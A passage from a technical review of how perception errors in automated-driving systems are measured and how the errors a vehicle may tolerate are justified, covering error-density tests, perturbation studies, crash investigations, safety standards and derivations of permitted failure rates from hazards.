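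For a false detection, the paper multiplies the average braking demand by the duration and calls the result false speed reduction. A phantom object that lasted 12 seconds and required gentle braking of 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s, while one that required 6.4 m/s² but lasted only 1.5 seconds scored 9.5 m/s. The measure is better read as an index of nuisance than as an actual loss of speed, because the worst phantom scored 200 m/s, or 720 km/h.

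On nuScenes, 76% to 93% of false detections and 70% to 84% of missed objects fell in the safe zone. The number of remaining errors that count as dangerous depends heavily on how the software decides whether a collision is possible. The paper's standard check tests whether the vehicle and the object could collide if each accelerated or swerved within set limits. Under this check, 2,946 missed objects across three detectors were critical or worse. A stricter check, which follows a single predicted path for each, reduced that number to 47. Neither check takes lane positions into account. The paper recommends the measures for finding errors to examine more closely, and explicitly does not recommend them for certifying safety.

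### How badly someone could be hurt

Braking demand does not distinguish a pedestrian from a lorry. Gamerdinger and colleagues therefore give every object a weight W = C · I, where C is how urgent a collision would be and I is how severe. Both run from 0 to 1. The basic formula for urgency uses the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3(\mathrm{TTC} - 2.5)}}$$

This gives 0.99 at 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. Other terms cover near misses and vehicles behind, and any pedestrian closer than about 5 or 6 m gets C = 1. The score for the whole scene is

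$$S = 1 - \frac{16w_0 + 4w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}{16c_0 + 4c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}$$

where w₀ is the weight of the worst error, w₁ that of the second worst, and the c values are the urgencies of the same objects. Suppose the system misses one pedestrian with C = 1 and I = 0.9, and correctly detects two cars with C = 0.5. If correct detections have a weight of 0, the score is 1 − 14.4/18.5, or 0.22. A plain average would be much kinder, since two of the three objects were found.

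In one example, the system misses a car that approaches from the left and is about to hit the vehicle. Over 28 frames, the safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are real, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. The test used simulated detectors with errors designed to produce such cases. The example shows that the safety score can fall as a collision approaches, but not how well the score would predict crashes with a real detector.

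The severity scale is also questionable at low speeds, where it can treat a substantial risk of serious injury as harmless. For a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 30 km/h, the underlying injury model gives a 34% probability of death or serious injury. Because this is below 50%, the method assigns the collision a severity of only 0.27, in the band where it expects no harm to the pedestrian.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes an older, stricter score from the same group. This 2020 method sets the score to zero if the system misses an object and the resulting collision would probably be fatal. The rule works more like a density limit, because good results elsewhere cannot make up for one unacceptable error.

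A tester could apply these formulas to segmentation if the ground truth gives each object's distance and speed. The tester would mark an object as missed when the network labels too few of its pixels correctly, then calculate its braking demand or severity. Wrong pixels that don't belong to any object would still need a density limit.

### Training on the near side of objects

Liao and colleagues tested whether a system drives more safely if its training puts more weight on the near side of each object. A point on an object gets the weight

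$$\omega = \left(\frac{\text{distance to the object's centre}}{\text{distance to the point}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where α is a chosen exponent, not the density threshold. For a truck centred 10 m away and α = 4, a point at 8 m has a weight of 2.4 and a point at 12 m a weight of 0.5.

They added these weights to the training of SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and also plans the vehicle's path. The collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs for each version, although NDS, a standard detection score, also fell from 52.4% to 51.5%. The test used recorded drives, so the vehicle never followed its plans and nobody reacted to them. The same weights could be used to train a segmentation network wherever the distance of each pixel is known, but whether this would also reduce collisions is an open question.

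### Disturbances on a public road

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran such tests on a real car. A Volkswagen Passat drove itself at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars and no lane markings while software altered the camera images in real time. A neural network converted each altered image directly into a steering command. Each disturbance usually had five levels of strength. The researchers started at the strongest and went down a level after every failure.

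They had first applied the disturbances to recorded images and measured the mean squared difference between the steering commands with and without them. The table compares this offline error, averaged over all levels, with what happened on the road.

| Disturbance | Offline steering error | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Failed at levels 2 to 5, steering too unstable to start |
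| Sun glare | 1.27 | Failed at levels 3 to 5, turned too little |
| Frost | 1.11 | Failed at levels 2 to 5, mostly collisions |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Finished at level 5 |
| Darkness | 0.56 | Failed at level 5, turned too little |
| Smoke | 0.40 | Failed at level 5, steering too unstable to start |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Failed at levels 3 to 5, turned too far |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | Failed at levels 3 to 5, turned too far |
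| Snow | 0.21 | Finished at level 5 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | Finished at level 5 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Failed at level 5, collision |

Of the 36 camera disturbances tested while driving, 21 caused no failure even at the strongest level. The rank correlation between offline error and failure on the road was 0.56, so offline error was a useful but limited predictor of failure. Gaussian noise and the high-pass filter produced the same offline error, but only the filter led to a collision.

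Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that none of the five worst cases offline were among the five worst on the road. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they made 119 road runs, roughly one for each combination of disturbance and level they tried. With a single run, the failure rate is either 0 or 100%, so many cases tie for worst and the choice of five is partly arbitrary.

The table omits artificial fog because it took 288 milliseconds per image, and the limit was 33. Artificial rain was also too slow. The researchers did test driving in some real conditions, with raindrops and mud on the windscreen, low sun, and a wet road. The original network failed in 11 of 12 runs. A version also trained on artificially altered images finished all 12. Both versions had learned to drive on the street used for these tests, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere.

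Passing the test with artificial raindrops did not guarantee passing with real ones. The original network passed with artificial drops at the highest level but failed all three runs with real drops, after covering between 35% and 61% of the route. The test with real drops used a longer route, which may explain some of the difference.

The Passat also drove with a lidar system that detects obstacles and plans a path around them. One kind of noise left 96% of its detections intact on recorded data, yet the vehicle failed at every noise level. Randomly removing lidar points left only 74% of the detections, but the vehicle finished even at the strongest level. During the drives, parked cars sometimes briefly disappeared from the detections, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. If so, when detections are lost can affect driving more than how many are lost.

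### Planning in fog

A larger study, *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), used recorded drives to test Alpamayo R1, a ten-billion-parameter model that plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving and writes a short explanation of its plan. The study altered the images from 1,996 scenes with noise, artificial fog, and changes in brightness.

| Disturbance | Average distance from the recorded path | Plans that changed by more than 5 m |
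|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 18.1% |
| Darkness | 2.06 m | 51.7% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 47.3% |
| Strongest noise | 2.30 m | 70.6% |

Heavy fog hardly changed the average error, but nearly half the plans changed by more than the 5 m limit. The limit applies to the L2 norm of the change over all 64 points of the plan, so it corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.6 m per point. That shift can still be enough to hit a parked car, but exceeding the limit does not mean that the vehicle would end up 5 m off course.

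A changed plan is not necessarily worse. The comparison path comes from the original drive in normal visibility, so a plan that sensibly slows down in fog counts as an error. The model never drove the vehicle, so the study cannot show how many of the new plans would have been dangerous.

Changes in the written explanation could be useful for monitoring. When a disturbance changed the explanation, the plan moved 5.3 times as far on average as when the explanation stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted even a one-word difference as a change, so many of these changes may be trivial.

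### Systems without a segmentation stage

Neither the Passat's camera network nor Alpamayo R1 produces a map of pixel labels in these tests, so a tester cannot use a density test on either. The tester could run a separate segmentation network on the same images, but its mistakes would not be the driving system's. The two might fail on different images, and even a perfect segmentation would not show that the steering network had detected the pedestrian. A segmentation failure would at most suggest that the image is difficult.

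Liu and colleagues trained a driving agent that used the internal features of a segmentation network rather than its final labels. A disturbance could change those features, and therefore the driving, without changing the predicted class of any pixel. In that case, the density test would show no new errors.

The test applies most directly to a vehicle whose planner reads the labels. For such a vehicle, the method from the Passat study would work well if the software replaced the label map on its way to the planner instead of altering the camera images. The replacement maps would contain errors that real segmentation networks have made in fog, in darkness or under attack. The tester would record the highest density in each frame and how close the vehicle came to anything it could hit. Dangerous drives in which every frame passed would matter most, because they would show that the limit is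 too loose.

### What crash investigations record

In October 2024, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system, after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA wanted to find out whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond properly. A preliminary evaluation is the first stage of a defect investigation, so opening one is not evidence of a defect. The regulator can close it or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall.

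In an earlier case, a Tesla drove under the trailer of a crossing lorry in Florida in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. Tesla suggested that neither the driver nor the system had detected the white trailer against a bright sky. This explanation does not establish what the software computed for any pixel, so it does not show that the software made a segmentation error by labelling the trailer as sky.

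In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to the official account quoted by Volk and colleagues, its software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and kept changing its prediction of her path. The vehicle also had lidar and radar, so the case is not direct evidence about cameras. But it weakens the argument that confusing one obstacle with another is harmless because the vehicle has to avoid both. If the planner uses the class to predict movement, a wrong class can make it mispredict where a moving obstacle will be a second later. A low penalty for such confusions is therefore safer for parked vehicles than for anything that moves.

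A crash report typically gives the speed, the weather, the outcome and whether the system was on. It rarely includes the camera images with the labels the software gave them, and without those nobody can compute an error density. The same crash could result from a missed pedestrian, a wrong prediction about a pedestrian the system had detected, or late braking. Crash records also leave out the drives in which similar errors had no consequences. Even if investigators found dense errors before every crash, they would need the same kind of data from ordinary drives to say how often such errors lead to a crash.

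## When an error may be accepted: safety standards and safety cases

A manufacturer has to justify its limit on pixel errors before the vehicle reaches the road, because crash records do not show what that limit should be. Safety standards describe what such a justification should contain, but none of the main ones appears to set the limit itself. The manufacturer has to start from the harm it wants to prevent and work out which errors it can allow.

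### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the established standard for vehicle electronics, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or software that departs from its specification. But a network that misses a pedestrian in fog may be working as designed. ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers such hazards, which arise from insufficient performance or an incomplete specification. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, so it allows some errors.

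In ISO 21448, an acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, for example at most one serious injury in ten million hours of driving. A validation target is a value the manufacturer uses to argue that it has met the criterion, such as a number of test hours without a particular dangerous behaviour.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed the requirements of ISO 21448 and found that a manufacturer may assess every risk qualitatively. They also found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although many of its other definitions depend on that term. These findings matter in practice because Germany's ordinance on autonomous vehicles treats compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

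ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the approach to AI in road vehicles. It describes how to derive requirements on a network and its data from a safety goal for the vehicle, and what evidence to include in an assurance argument. It is a framework, so the developer still has to choose the measure and the limit.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products that reached its third edition in 2023, calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, report that the voting draft required evidence on perception to include at least the rates of missed and falsely detected objects. Other relevant measures, which could include the share of images that fail a density test, were optional.

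The United Nations has also moved towards safety cases. On 24 June 2026, its forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the framework as built around a safety case and a safety management system. Vehicles must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human, according to the news agency WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). These requirements apply to the whole vehicle, so a limit on wrong pixels would not belong among them.

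Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption, while the summary of The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date would fit the UN Regulation, because countries normally have six months to object to a new regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a working group was still revising the document that explains how to interpret the rules in September 2026.

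An older UN rule, for automated lane keeping on motorways, comes closer to specifying what the sensors must detect. Hoss and colleagues note that it requires tests with small targets, such as pedestrians, near the edges of the system's minimum field of view. A tester can convert this requirement about objects and distances into pixels.

### From a hazard to a permitted rate

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) argue in *The missing link* that safety cases tend not to explain how a network's performance affects the vehicle's safety. One template they discuss gives "at most 89 crashes per million miles" as a claim about the vehicle and "correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images" as a claim about a network, but doesn't explain how the second figure affects the first.

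Their method starts with a situation in which the wrong behaviour causes a crash, such as approaching a stopped car without braking. Engineers then work out which sequences of misperceptions would cause that behaviour. For each hazard, the probability of a crash is the product

$$P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{misperceptions} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{both})$$

The method adds up these products for all the listed hazards, then adds an allowance for unlisted ones. The manufacturer can treat the permitted total as a risk budget and divide it among the hazards.

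In their example, a car with a lidar detector running at 10 frames a second approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Physical analysis and simulation showed that a crash occurs only if braking is interrupted for at least 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracker, which keeps a record of objects between frames, loses a vehicle only after nine missed frames in a row. The detector therefore has to miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames to cause a crash. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more can be calculated from the miss rate per frame.

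| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate, 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Share of all scenes, upper limit | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Combining the two columns gives at most one dangerous sequence in about 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume that every such sequence ends in a crash and that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 m. They do not convert the result into hours, but at 40 km/h it amounts to one crash every 125 hours of driving. This crash rate is an upper limit based on pessimistic assumptions, but it is far too high to support approval.

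Crowded scenes account for 89% of this limit, although the detector missed a smaller share of the cars in them. This is because the sample has only 67 crowded frames, which makes the upper limit on the miss rate much higher. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured miss rate, the probability in that column would fall by a factor of several hundred. More test data would therefore greatly lower the calculated risk without any change to the detector.

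The assumption that misses are independent has the opposite effect. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for unusual cars, which the detector is likely to miss in every frame. If the detector missed one stopped car in a thousand in every frame, the rate of dangerous sequences would be at least ten times their limit.

The number of bad frames a vehicle can tolerate also depends on how hard it can brake. The vehicle in the example could brake at no more than 2.86 m/s². Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, analyse a similar approach at 54 km/h with braking of up to 8 m/s². A collision becomes possible only after about two seconds without braking, and one in the most severe injury class only after 3.6 seconds. But their classes describe injuries to belted people in the front seats. A crash at 19 km/h falls in the lowest class, which would be too low for a pedestrian hit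 at that speed.

This method could use a density test to define a misperception in a single frame. The error would be a window in the critical region reaching the density threshold, instead of the detector missing the car ahead. The tester would measure how often this happens in each situation and under each condition, such as fog or darkness.

### Deriving the settings from a hazard

The same reasoning can supply the settings. The example below uses assumed values and does not come from the sources. The hazard is that a car fails to brake for a small child standing in its path. The car's camera has a focal length of 2,300 pixels.

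| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest object to be avoided | A child, seen from the front | 25 cm wide |
| Braking distance | 50 km/h, braking at 6 m/s² | 16.1 m |
| Reaction distance | 0.5 seconds | 6.9 m |
| Planner's buffer | The car stops short of the child | 2 m |
| Reserve for bad frames | Five frames at 10 a second | 6.9 m |
| Specified distance | Sum of the four distances | About 32 m |
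| Size of one pixel at that distance | 32 m ÷ 2,300 | 1.39 cm |
| k_safe | 25 cm ÷ 1.39 cm | 18 pixels |

At 100 km/h, the same calculation gives a distance of 94 m, where the child is six pixels wide. The border tolerance would allow errors in two of those six columns. If the network cannot pass a test with such small windows, the vehicle needs a lower speed, a camera with a longer lens, or another sensor.

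The threshold α depends on the planner, so geometry alone is not enough to determine it. Suppose tests with injected errors show that the planner misses the child once 40% of an 18-by-18-pixel patch of the body is wrong, or 130 of 324 pixels. The border tolerance may exclude up to 36 of these, so the test might count only 94. The threshold therefore has to be 94/324, or 0.29, well below the 0.5 used in the 2021 demonstration. Even a new version of the same planner might need a different value.

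The same speed and distances give the width of the critical region. For a car 1.8 m wide with 30 cm of clearance on each side, and a child who could run into its path at 3 m/s, the region's half-width in pixels at a distance of z metres is

$$\frac{2300}{z}\left(0.9 + 0.3 + 3 \cdot \frac{z}{13.9}\right)$$

where 13.9 m/s is the car's speed. This gives 583 pixels at 32 m and 773 pixels at 10 m. The demonstration's rectangle would extend 614 pixels from the centre of a full-size image, so it is wide enough at 32 m but too narrow within about 24 m. A slower car needs a wider region, because the child has more time to reach its path. At 30 km/h, the region at 10 m would extend beyond the edge of the image.

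The last step is to set a permitted rate. Suppose the manufacturer allows one collision of this kind in ten million hours, and the car encounters a child in its path once in a thousand hours. The car may then fail to detect one such child in 10,000 in time to stop. The reserve covers five bad frames, so this failure occurs only if six frames in a row are bad.

### Why a verdict on one frame is not a rate

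How many frames may fail depends on whether the failures are independent, although any single frame is judged the same way in either case. If they are independent, 21% of frames may fail, because 0.21 to the sixth power is just under 0.01%. If every failure lasts for the whole approach, only 0.01% of approaches may begin with one.

At 10 frames a second, a failure rate of 1% means 360 failed frames an hour. These could be single frames spread over the hour, or one unbroken failure of 36 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 500 m. The probability that ten given consecutive frames all fail is 10⁻²⁰ if failures are independent, but close to 1% if they share a lasting cause, such as fog or a printed patch.

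In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) estimate the collision rate by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. From drone recordings of German motorways, they estimate that missing a vehicle ahead would be dangerous about 20% of the time. Human drivers there have about one severe accident per 130,000 hours. To have only one per million hours, an automated car could have at most one severe miss per 200,000 hours.

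Oboril and colleagues then tested a lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings. It had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. They count every frame as a new situation, which gives 12 misses an hour and a collision every 0.4 hours. Counting the three misses as three events would give a collision every 2.3 hours. Both results are very poor, as expected from a basic detector and worst-case assumptions about the traffic, but counting events instead of frames changes the result almost sixfold. Oboril and colleagues recognise the problem and plan to include the duration of errors.

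Their model also treats perception errors and dangerous situations as independent, but rain can cause both, since it obscures the view and makes the road slippery. Salay and colleagues avoid this assumption by measuring the misperception rate within each situation, which requires enough test data from every situation.

Demonstrating such low rates by driving alone is hardly feasible. An annex to ISO 21448 reduces the effort by setting the target for a dangerous behaviour, which is more common than the harm it causes:

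$$R = \frac{A}{P_E \, P_C \, P_S}$$

The tolerable rate of the behaviour, R, is the tolerable rate of harm, A, divided by the product of three probabilities: that the behaviour occurs where it can cause harm, that nobody prevents the accident, and that the accident is severe enough to count. If A is one in ten million hours and the probabilities are 10%, 50% and 20%, the car may fail to brake at most once in 100,000 hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300,000 hours without a failure to brake, instead of 30 million hours without the harm itself.

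Putze and colleagues point out that several behaviours can lead to the same harm, so the calculation has to add up their contributions, which the annex does not do. In their example, ice falling from a lorry can injure people in the car behind because the car follows too closely or because it swerves badly. Similarly, a segmentation network can miss a child because of fog, darkness or a dirty lens, and the permitted rate has to cover all these causes together. The annex also takes the three probabilities from field data, although they depend on the vehicle. A car that mostly takes motorways, for example, will meet more lorries.

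### Weather has a frequency, but an attacker chooses the moment

These calculations can include natural disturbances because their frequency can be estimated. Salay and colleagues suggest using weather records for rain and visibility. If dense fog makes up 0.2% of driving time and the car fails to detect 5% of children in it, fog alone accounts for the entire allowance of one in 10,000. The manufacturer can improve the network or program the car not to drive in dense fog.

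An attacker can wait until a pedestrian is crossing, so multiplying by the usual frequency of pedestrians would understate the risk. ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 vehicle cybersecurity standard, therefore rates how feasible an attack is. One of its methods bases the rating on the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment an attacker needs, and on how limited the opportunity is. The standard then combines this rating with the severity of the possible damage.

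By these measures, a printed patch is more feasible than a slight change to every pixel, but both usually require a copy of the network. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe attacks that need even less. In one experiment, sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. Another attack uses patches that reflect headlights and mislead sign recognition only at night. Neither attack targets segmentation, but both show that an attacker may not need to touch the vehicle.

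An attack can also suddenly become more feasible if someone publishes the network's weights or a ready-made attack. A working patch on a busy road can affect every passing car that uses the same network. A low feasibility rating may justify leaving an attack out of the tests for now, but it should not go into the risk calculation as a small probability. For feasible attacks, the worst case within the attacker's means has to pass the density test.

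### Arguments for and against accepting bounded error

Some error may be acceptable because the standards aim for the absence of unreasonable risk. No network labels every pixel correctly, but a limit derived from a hazard helps engineers decide which errors to fix first. Unlike a required mIoU of 80%, such a limit also gives an assessor specific assumptions to dispute, such as the child's width or the braking rate.

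A critic could object that the derivation rests on too many assumptions to be as precise as it looks. This objection is serious for the permitted rate, which changes by a factor of about 2,000 depending on whether failures are independent. It is weaker for k_safe, which depends on object size, the camera and the braking distance. A manufacturer could reasonably use the derived window size, treat the permitted rate as provisional, and assume that failures persist until tests show otherwise.

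Hazards that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Salay and colleagues suggest that a list of typical pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles in the United States, could help estimate the remainder. But they note that this assumes data on human crashes also apply to automated cars. A network may fail to recognise a person in an unusual costume whom any human driver would see. The new UN rules require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in use and record safety-relevant data, so manufacturers may discover such failures and tighten the limits. But they may discover a failure only after a car has hit someone, which is a good reason to start with low speeds and few vehicles.

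A lidar or radar may detect what the camera misses, so one could also object that the limit is too strict. A manufacturer can take credit for a second sensor, but only to the extent that the two sensors do not fail together. Dense fog can impair both a camera and a lidar, so multiplying their separate failure rates would understate the risk.

The last objection is that a low average rate can hide a high rate for a small group, such as wheelchair users, if the network's training data included few of them. ISO 21448 addresses this by also requiring that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. A manufacturer that knows its network regularly misses wheelchairs therefore cannot excuse the error by pointing out how rarely the car encounters one. To find out whether its network has such a weakness, the manufacturer has to report the density test's failures separately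 for each group.
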